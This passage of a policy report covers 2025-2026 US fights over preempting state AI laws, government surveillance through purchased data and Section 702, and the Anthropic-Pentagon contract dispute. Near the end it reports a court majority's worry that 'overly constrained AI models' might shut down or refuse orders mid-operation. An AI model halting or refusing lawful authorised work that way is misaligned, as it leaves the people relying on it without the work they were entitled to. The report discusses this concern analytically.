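Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a process that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. To keep the moratorium in the bill, they made it a condition of new broadband money, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, but then opposed it. She said Congress should not block the states until it had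 passed its own protections, including for children and privacy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes such moratoriums, attributes the defeat to how Republicans had to draft the provision to fit the budget rules. It doubts that almost every senator objected to the idea.

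### The December order and Utah's bill

Republican leaders tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his executive order on December 11. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until one exists.

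The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The second argument is hard to make because few federal regulations deal with AI.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. As far as federal law allows, states on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the money left in a $42 billion broadband program after a state has paid for its networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

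The order also treats state law as a source of political bias. It cites a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which, according to the order, might force AI models to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. This could happen if, for example, a lender altered an accurate model because it rejected one group more often. But the Colorado law mainly required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination, and did not prescribe a model's outputs. The order asked the FTC chairman to explain when a state law that requires changes to "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

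Trump's order directed two White House advisers to draft a preemption proposal for Congress that exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and a state government's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

Two months later, in February 2026, the White House tried to persuade Utah not to pass HB 286, a bill it called "unfixable." The bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children, and it would have protected employees who reported problems. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican and former Google employee. The bill failed when the legislative session ended in March. Bills fail for many reasons, but a letter from the White House has a lot of influence in a Republican legislature,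 and it is cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit.

HB 286 had little to do with surveillance, and its rules on severe risks are the kind the administration most wanted to reserve for the federal government. But it was partly a child safety bill, so the episode casts doubt on how much the order's child safety exception protects such bills.

### The National Policy Framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20, makes just over 30 recommendations to Congress in three pages. Leading Republicans, including Cruz and House Speaker Mike Johnson, welcomed it. A month earlier, Vance had said the White House was "on top of" the problems he described, so the framework may show what he meant.

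The White House's AI framework proposes nothing about companies using AI to surveil adults. It doesn't use the word "surveillance" or mention data brokers, face recognition, workplace monitoring or personalized prices. Kraus (2026) likewise found in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that it had some proposals to protect children's privacy "but nothing to protect adults".

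The White House asked Congress to confirm that existing privacy protections for children apply to AI, including limits on using their data for model training and targeted advertising. It also wanted parents to have tools to manage their children's privacy settings. A related recommendation would protect people from unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness by restricting the sale or distribution of those copies, but it would not stop a company from recording someone's voice.

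The White House may have left this out of the framework simply because it regarded privacy as a separate subject. House Republicans introduced their general privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, a month later. Even so, the framework covers electricity bills, copyright and job training.

The framework's proposals on political bias would restrict only the government. Congress would prevent federal officials from pressuring AI companies to change content for "partisan or ideological agendas", and people could seek redress if an agency tried to dictate what an AI platform told them. Google could still decide on its own to favor one party in Gemini's answers, which is close to what Vance feared. The proposals might even help Google do so by making it harder for officials to object.

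The First Amendment is a good reason not to go further. It restricts the government's power to tell private speakers what to say, and in 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that it generally protects a social network's choices about which posts to show. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to a chatbot's answers, but a law requiring political balance would be challenged in court. The framework is hard to reconcile with the earlier order on "woke AI", under which officials use contracts to influence models' answers.

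The framework is much more specific about what states may not do. It gives three examples of rules that states shouldn't make:

- rules on the development of AI;
- penalties for a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law;
- undue burdens on using AI for "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI".

States would keep their zoning powers over data centers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. How much power states keep over AI would depend largely on what "general applicability" means. Kraus explains that in some contexts lawyers use the phrase for laws that apply to a subject without singling it out. By that definition, a ban on all fraud would count, but one limited to fraud by chatbot would not.

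Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the framework "thin on details". That is fair, though a three-page list of requests could not be expected to include the definitions that decide lawsuits. Congress would have to write those, and lobbyists began using the framework before it did. Kraus reports that NetChoice, a technology trade association, quickly cited the framework's warning against "open-ended liability" in a campaign against an AI bill in Tennessee.

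### Blackburn's draft

Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a rival plan of nearly 300 pages, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from her office, describes it as "one federal rulebook" that would put Trump's order into law. It would be far more demanding than the framework. AI developers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and people could sue them over defective systems. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

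Blackburn's draft comes closer than the framework to addressing both of Vance's worries. Online platforms would have to tell users when an algorithm selects what they see, and let them switch to one that doesn't rely on their personal data, though platforms could still collect that data. To address political bias, independent auditors would check high-risk AI systems every year for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Their results would depend heavily on the test they used, as researchers' measurements of bias have. The draft would also write the "woke AI" purchasing rules into law.

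The draft might override relatively little state law, despite the talk of one rulebook. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft treats state law differently in each part. Some parts would displace conflicting state laws, while those on children's safety expressly let states go further. A general clause would preserve any "generally applicable law", and the law firm thinks many state rules on bias audits and transparency could survive under it. Companies could then have to obey both a demanding federal law and many existing state laws. The National Law Review warned them not to expect lower compliance costs from the draft.

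Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act that same week to protect states' right to pass AI laws. So within days in March, the White House wanted Congress to override state laws and impose few requirements on companies, a prominent Republican wanted it to impose many, and Democrats wanted it to let states pass their own AI laws.

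### The bills since then, and the midterms

Later bills focused on the most advanced models. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft's central bargain is that the federal government would regulate advanced AI and states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. The time limit was a concession to people who feared that Congress would block the states and then do nothing more.

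The two sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the bill and narrowed its preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases, and the changes helped win the endorsement of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The House referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

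Senators were working on a stronger version of the same trade. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a September draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. By October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, had her own framework for the most advanced models. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that such a law would help only if it overrode state laws.

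None of this was mainly about surveillance. A company could comply with every safety rule in the FRONTIER Act and still build detailed files on its users. Among the main federal bills of 2026, the SECURE Data Act would have done the most about commercial surveillance.

The Republican-led Congress declined to pass laws restricting AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Sponsors of unfinished bills will have to start again when Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. Some Democrats want to move quickly, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a debate among Senate Democrats about how.

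The elections made a weak federal ceiling much less likely, because Democrats can keep one from reaching a vote, but they didn't make a strong federal law likely. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a Trump veto. Any compromise would probably resemble the Senate draft, with real duties for the largest developers in return for some preemption. Until a federal law passes, Morgan Lewis (2026), in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, is probably right to tell companies to keep complying with state laws.

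Democrats can investigate companies without Trump's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers say they will pursue, with separate headings for surveillance and for platforms and privacy. A committee with subpoena power can demand internal documents that the Gemini plaintiffs couldn't get.

### Three state laws under the federal proposals

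The effect of a preemption clause depends more on its wording than on how its supporters describe it. The White House framework isn't written as law, so any prediction about its effect assumes that Congress would adopt its language largely unchanged. The SECURE Data Act, by contrast, is a bill, and it would override state laws that relate to its provisions. Judges have often read phrases like "relate to" broadly. In 1992, for example, the Supreme Court held that a similar phrase in the Airline Deregulation Act prevented states from policing airline fare advertising.

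**Illinois's biometric law**, which requires written consent before a company scans someone's face or records a voiceprint, would probably survive under the framework. The law doesn't mention AI and covers fingerprint time clocks as well as face recognition, so it looks like a law of general applicability that protects consumers. It restricts measuring a face with any technology. A shop could object that the law burdens the use of AI for something that is lawful without it, since a guard may study customers' faces without asking them, but a guard who looks at a face isn't measuring it.

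The law is more vulnerable where a developer collects face scans to train a model. People in Illinois have used it against companies that built face recognition systems from photos on the internet. Under the framework, a developer could argue that such a suit regulates AI development, which states would not be allowed to do. The text doesn't specify whether applying a general privacy law to training data counts as regulating development.

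The SECURE Data Act is a greater threat to the Illinois law. It would require consent for sensitive data, which in laws of this type normally includes biometric data, so the Illinois law would clearly relate to its provisions. People in Illinois would probably keep a right to consent but lose the right to sue, as they did in the case Facebook settled.

**California's rules on automated decisions** are the most at risk of the three under the framework. An employer has duties to warn and explain when software rejects an applicant, but not when a person does so after reading a résumé. Those duties add a burden to using AI for something an employer may lawfully do without it. Kraus thinks the White House may have had Colorado's law in mind here, for much the same reason.

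California would reply that the burden isn't "undue" and that its rules cover any software that replaces human judgment, including programs nobody would call AI. It could add that the rules are part of a general consumer privacy law. A judge might accept these arguments, but the company would have the better one, because the rules apply only when a machine makes the decision.

The SECURE Data Act could affect California's rules differently for customers and workers. The bill has its own right to opt out of profiling that leads to important decisions, so it would probably override California's rules for such decisions about loans or housing. But it gives no rights to people as employees. A company could argue that Congress meant to leave workers without such rights, while California could argue that Congress hadn't dealt with workers at all. California's reading seems more natural, but the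 bill's wording is broad enough that the company could win.

**California's law on companion chatbots**, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to chatbots designed for social relationships. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when any user talks about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

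SB 243 is specifically about AI, so it isn't generally applicable in the narrow sense. But the framework says that generally applicable laws include "particular laws to protect children", which could exempt all child protection laws or only those that aren't specifically about AI. Kraus notes that the narrow reading would conflict with Trump's order, which promised not to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety. The rules for children would probably survive, partly because few members of Congress want to vote against them. The rule on suicide is less secure because it also protects adults, and the right to sue may be the sort of liability the White House wants to avoid.

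The SECURE Data Act is about personal data, so it would probably not affect most of SB 243. The general clause in Blackburn's draft would help the first two laws, and the draft would let states protect minors more than it does.

| State law | White House framework | SECURE Data Act | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: consent for face and voice scans | Probably survives, but unclear for AI training | Probably overridden | Probably survives |
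| California: automated decisions | Probably overridden, at least in part | Probably overridden for customers, unclear for workers | Probably survives |
| California: companion chatbots | Probably survives for children, unclear for adults | Probably survives | Survives for children where stricter, unclear for adults |

### The case for one standard

Supporters of preemption say a small company can't keep track of 50 sets of state rules. A large company has a legal department, while a start-up may have only its founder to read the laws. Trump makes this argument in his order, and Londono calls the patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

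The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives some of its money from technology companies. In 2022 it estimated that 50 different state privacy laws would cost businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year in states other than their own, including at least $20 billion for small businesses. The projection assumed that every state would pass its own law, and it left out benefits to the people whose data the laws protect. In 2019 the same think tank had estimated that a single federal law modeled on the rules in Europe and California would cost about $122 billion a year. If both figures are even roughly right, the content of the rules affects the cost at least as much as the number of legislatures writing them.

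An invented example separates the cost of privacy duties from the cost of differences between state laws. Suppose a small company with sales of $2 million spends $100,000 to comply with its first state privacy law and $5,000 to adjust to each of 18 similar laws. The total is $190,000, or 9.5% of its sales. The same bill would be less than 0.01% of sales for a company a thousand times larger. One federal law with the same content would save the small company the $90,000 it spends adjusting to the other state laws. To save it the remaining $100,000, Congress would have to remove the duties themselves.

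Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, set largely the same rules for all member countries in 2018. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left the market after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably had little value, but the study suggests that one demanding standard can be hard on small developers too.

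State lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small companies without Congress. Most state privacy laws exempt small businesses, and California applies its strictest rules on advanced AI only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument that state rules burden small companies is therefore weak for these laws, but it is stronger for Illinois's biometric law, which has no general exemption for small businesses.

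The interstate-market argument for national rules applies to companies of any size. An AI model trained in one state serves customers in all of them, and Ohio voters don't elect the California legislators whose rules may shape the product they use. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that the Constitution gave it power over interstate commerce so that it could remove such barriers, and that it shouldn't wait for the courts to do so. This argument is the best version of Vance's complaint about California, and it would apply equally if Texas wrote the rules.

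Defenders of state AI laws reply that courts already strike down laws that discriminate against other states, and that a state may otherwise decide what companies sell within its borders. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The Court decided only that California's rule was lawful, not whether separate state rules are a good idea for a technology that is expensive to build in several versions.

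The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* sets out the view that America needs one light standard to win an "AI Cold War" with China. The argument has some force for rules on how companies train and release their most powerful models, since a mistake by one state could affect national security, but very little for a law that makes a supermarket ask before scanning faces. China also regulates AI, and since 2023 has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, so rules alone don't decide which country leads. A supporter of preemption could fairly answer that Chinese companies at least face one national set of rules.

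### The case against a ceiling

Opponents of preemption point out that states have passed 23 general privacy laws while Congress has passed none. States have also moved faster on newer practices. Since November 2025, for example, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The FTC was still investigating this kind of pricing a year later. If Congress had imposed the moratorium in the summer of 2025, New York's rule might never have taken effect.

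Supporters reply that state activity is itself the problem, and that Congress will act once it has settled who is in charge. But Congress seems less likely to act if it preempts state laws first. Companies that dislike the patchwork of state laws have a strong reason to accept some federal duties in exchange for ending it, and the Senate draft relies on that bargain. If Congress preempted state laws without requiring anything in return, companies would have less reason to accept those duties. A time limit like the three years in the June draft would keep some of the pressure on them, though Congress could extend it.

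National rules that blocked stricter state laws but required little themselves would also take away protections people have now. Supporters answer that general laws against fraud and deception would remain, but those laws rarely stop a company that discloses its monitoring in its terms of service.

A federal law's effect on the woman who told a chatbot about her diabetes would depend on which proposal passes. In Ohio, the company now only has to avoid misleading her. The White House framework proposes no privacy rights for adults, so it would give her nothing new, and a broad reading of its preemption clause could weaken the consent rules that protect people like her in Virginia and Washington. The SECURE Data Act would require the company to get her consent in every state, which would leave her better off in Ohio and in most of the 26 other states without a general privacy law. It would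 also strengthen her consent rights in California, where the company may now use her diagnosis until she tells it to stop. In Washington, however, she would probably lose the right to sue.

So a federal ceiling can still help many people if its rules are strong enough. The objection to the SECURE Data Act is that it would also stop states from going further, even when they want to respond to a kind of monitoring Congress hasn't thought of. A federal floor with the same rules would help the woman in Ohio without taking anything from the one in Washington, but companies would still face the patchwork of state laws they want Congress to remove.

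## How is surveillance by companies connected to surveillance by the government?

Vance warned about companies, and most of the rules described so far apply to companies. But federal agencies also use the personal data that companies collect. They buy it from brokers, order phone and email providers to hand it over, and hire contractors to search it. One objection to Vance's warning is that the government is itself a large user of AI surveillance, often with companies' help, and that unlike companies, it can arrest or deport people. The evidence supports most of this objection.

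### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Bomboy (2026) quotes it in full in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*. Officers who want to search a home or a phone usually need a warrant. To get one, they must convince a judge that they have "probable cause", which means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe the particular place to be searched and things to be seized, so officers can't get one to search a whole town. The amendment doesn't bind companies, so a supermarket that scans every customer's face may break a state law but can't violate the Fourth Amendment.

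For decades, the Fourth Amendment did little to protect information that people had given to a business. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that bank customers had no constitutional right to keep their account records from investigators, and it soon applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers people dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly today, almost none of the data a phone collects would be protected from the police, because some company nearly always receives it.

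Carpenter v. United States narrowed the doctrine in 2018. Investigators had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that getting a week or more of such records is a search, because they reveal where someone sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and nobody with a phone can avoid creating them. It did not decide the rule for shorter periods or for national security.

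On June 29, 2026, the Court went further in Chatrie v. United States. Police investigating a robbery had used a geofence warrant to ask Google which phones were near the scene. The main question was whether getting a few hours of location data from a company like Google is a search, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court held that it is, even though the data covered only two hours and the phone's owner had shared it with Google, as ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) explains. The lower courts now have to decide whether this warrant was specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

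### Buying the data instead

In both cases, investigators got the data by demanding it from a company. Agencies that buy data argue that buying it is different. If the FBI wants to know which phones were at a protest, it generally needs a warrant to get that information from a phone company or Google. But a data broker may have the same phones' locations, gathered from weather apps or advertising auctions, and the FBI believes it may buy them without a warrant. Even if the broker's file contains no names, it is easy to identify people from location records.

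Because of a gap in federal law, data can go from an app to a broker and then to a government agency without a judge seeing a request. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without a legal demand such as a subpoena. But it lets them give many of the same records to private buyers, and it generally doesn't cover data brokers.

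FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed on March 18, 2026, a month after Vance's interview, that the bureau does this. FedScoop (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked him to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and that its purchases were "consistent with the Constitution" and with the 1986 act. He also said the data had produced "valuable intelligence", according to The Washington Times (2026). His answer reversed what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023.

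Government agencies were buying commercial data before this administration took office. In 2022, a panel advising the director of national intelligence warned that this data covered nearly everyone and included information that agencies could once get only by targeting someone. In 2024, the Biden White House still opposed the main bill to restrict these purchases.

The legal argument for buying data from brokers is that the government isn't forcing anyone to hand it over. The broker sells willingly, and the phone's owner accepted an app's terms. An advertiser or a foreign company could buy the same data, so it would be odd to bar only the FBI from buying it. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, defended the purchases as legitimate.

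But the argument depends on a weak form of consent, since few people who install a weather app realize they are agreeing to let the FBI track them. Chatrie weakens the argument further, because the Supreme Court found that people can expect their location to stay private even after they share it with a company. On the other hand, courts have long let the police accept evidence that a private party gathered independently and gave them voluntarily. The Court hasn't decided whether buying location data is a search, and both sides now have a serious argument.

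AI makes the purchases more useful. According to TechSpot, Wyden told the hearing that they were "particularly dangerous" because AI can comb through huge amounts of private information. Guariglia, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) for a House hearing in June. He argues that Americans' privacy used to depend partly on the high cost of following anyone. A language model could now infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque by combining visits to its website, reactions to its posts and the phone's location during services. This is the same technique as the commercial inference described earlier, and the government also benefits from the low price of reading text.

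Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, argues that the danger of federal abuse of purchased data used to be theoretical but now feels more immediate. That is a judgment about the people in charge, and outsiders have little information to test it. In November, Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, called for Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data. This would be a modest step, but without it nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the FBI buys a few files for murder cases or a continuous feed covering the whole country.

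The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban the government from buying digital data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. In June 2026, EFF was still asking Congress to enact it. Wyden has urged Congress to pass a broader bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which has not become law either.

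### Section 702

Congress spent more of 2026 arguing about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When someone in the United States exchanges messages with a target, the agencies collect those messages too. The FBI can then search the collection for a particular American without a warrant.

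The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94%. According to *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026), Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said in February that there were still more than 200,000 a year. His figure appears to be out of date. But the number did rise by about a third in 2025, from 5,518 the year before, which the official report describes as "slightly increased".

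Courts disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that a federal appeals court gave some support to a warrant requirement in 2019 and that a trial judge agreed in December 2024. The special court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance has rejected the requirement. Durbin and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, reintroduced the SAFE Act, which would require agencies to get a warrant before reading the Americans' messages they find. The administration wanted to extend the existing law for 18 months without changes.

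Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House failed to pass even a short extension of Section 702 on June 11. Section 702 lapsed the next day. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) attributes the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

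The surveillance continued anyway. The intelligence court approves the program a year at a time. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, explains that the court's orders remain valid until they expire, even if the law behind them is gone. Yahoo refused to obey such an order during a similar gap in 2008, and the court made it comply, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. The court last approved the program on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027.

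That gives Congress a few months. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, and some members of both parties hoped to add it to the annual defense bill. On November 12, Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 26 others asked congressional leaders to keep it out of that bill. Several signatories want a warrant rule and a ban on purchases from data brokers, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). As of November 18, negotiators on the defense bill had not decided whether to include the renewal.

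The government's best argument for Section 702 is the program's value. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, by the government's count, the program contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. This is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but it doesn't show that the FBI needs to search them for information about Americans without asking a judge. Officials defend those searches separately, saying a warrant would often be impossible to get in time, or at all, because the American may be a hacker's victim and not a suspect.

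### What federal agencies do with AI

Immigration enforcement provides the best-documented recent uses of AI surveillance. In late January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an inventory of more than 200 uses of AI, almost 40% more than in July 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) added 25 of them. The total is a poor measure of surveillance because a program for summarizing documents counts the same as one for finding people. Two of the tools Lau and Frame describe are clearly for finding people.

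ELITE, made by the software company Palantir, uses generative AI to extract addresses from records and maps possible targets for deportation. Mobile Fortify is a face recognition app that draws on more than 1.2 billion images. Agents had used it over 100,000 times since May 2025, and the department had not completed the privacy assessments the law requires. NBC News documented agents using face recognition on enforcement targets and on bystanders, including protesters and journalists.

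Software needs to be very accurate to search a database that large without producing false matches. If it wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, comparing one photo with 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 false matches. At one in a billion, there would still be about one. These rates are invented, and an agent would normally see only the closest matches, but the example shows why a match on a phone is weak evidence on its own. ICE may detain a person it misidentifies, which is more serious than a supermarket making a misidentified shopper leave.

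Some government surveillance combines data that people gave directly to the government rather than to a company. The law requires people to give their tax information to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and in April 2025, the Treasury and DHS agreed that the IRS would share taxpayers' information with ICE. Tax law lets the IRS help with certain criminal investigations, but the agency asking must already have the person's name and address. In February 2026, a federal judge found that the IRS had illegally disclosed confidential information to ICE more than 42,000 times. An appeals panel had earlier declined to block the data-sharing arrangement itself.

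Flock Safety, a private company, sells license plate cameras to police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations. Police customers can let other agencies search their records. In August 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Customs and Border Protection had been able to search more than 80,000 of the cameras. Flock acknowledged pilot programs with federal immigration agencies and paused them. That October, researchers at the University of Washington reported that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also appeared to have had access to the cameras of at least ten departments that had not explicitly agreed to it.

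The government argues that license plates are visible to everyone, and courts generally allow police to read them without a warrant. That argument is convincing for one camera, but tens of thousands of cameras can record where a car goes for months, which is much closer to what Carpenter covered. Residents who supported the cameras as a way to catch car thieves may also not have expected their use in deportations.

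Palantir makes software that connects an organization's separate databases so that staff can search them together. Under a five-year agreement DHS made in February 2026, ICE, Customs and Border Protection and other parts of the department can buy up to $1 billion of Palantir's software without holding a separate competition for each purchase. According to Lau and Frame, the software will combine financial records, travel history and biometric data in automated risk assessments.

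Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says the company collects no data and that calling its product surveillance is like "accusing Excel of being a surveillance tool". He is right that Palantir isn't a data broker, since its customers supply the data. But surveillance also includes linking records and acting on them, and DHS is buying the software to do both. The software makes these steps much easier than the comparison with Excel suggests.

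The administration says it is enforcing immigration law and looking for fraud. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data because "information silos" hid waste and duplicated work. Some of these aims are reasonable. If agencies can't compare their records, the government will pay some benefits to people who have died. But Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 partly because it feared that agencies would merge their files on citizens, and linking files also spreads errors. A DHS tool for checking voters' citizenship kept flagging naturalized Americans as noncitizens, and the department had to correct information it had sent to at least five states.

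### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While these programs grew, Anthropic tried to limit how the government could use its AI model, Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to a summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

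The Pentagon said the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. It also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

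The dispute mattered even if neither side wanted mass surveillance, because "lawful" covers a lot. The government considers it lawful to buy Americans' location data without a warrant. Under a contract limited only by the law, an agency that took this view could also have Claude read the data and build a profile of everyone in it. Anthropic's ban was meant to rule that out. The Pentagon's wish to keep its options open isn't evidence that it planned to do this. It also had a reasonable general argument, since an unelected company would otherwise be deciding what the armed forces may do.

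Relations worsened after Semafor reported a tense exchange between Anthropic and Palantir officials about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputed that account. On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that can force companies to support national defense. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

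On February 27, ten days after Vance's interview, Trump ordered all federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth labeled the company a "supply-chain risk to national security", a label the government had never publicly given an American firm. Both directives allowed six months to phase out Anthropic's model, Claude, because until that month it had been the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran despite the ban.

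Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work, and xAI had reached one the week before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In early March, OpenAI said it was adding terms to stop the use of its tools for mass surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially acquired personal data. If the Pentagon could accept such terms from OpenAI, it can't have objected to Anthropic's simply because they restricted surveillance. The two companies' terms may have differed in how much say they left the supplier.

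Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She called the designation in her case "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She wrote that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of the company for its "arrogance".

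On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an important operation, and it rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "supply-chain risk," which suggests hidden sabotage more than a published ban. The majority's concern about a model refusing an order in combat is real, but it applies more to weapons than to surveillance.

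Both rulings were in force after September because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. But Lin's ruling still blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic.

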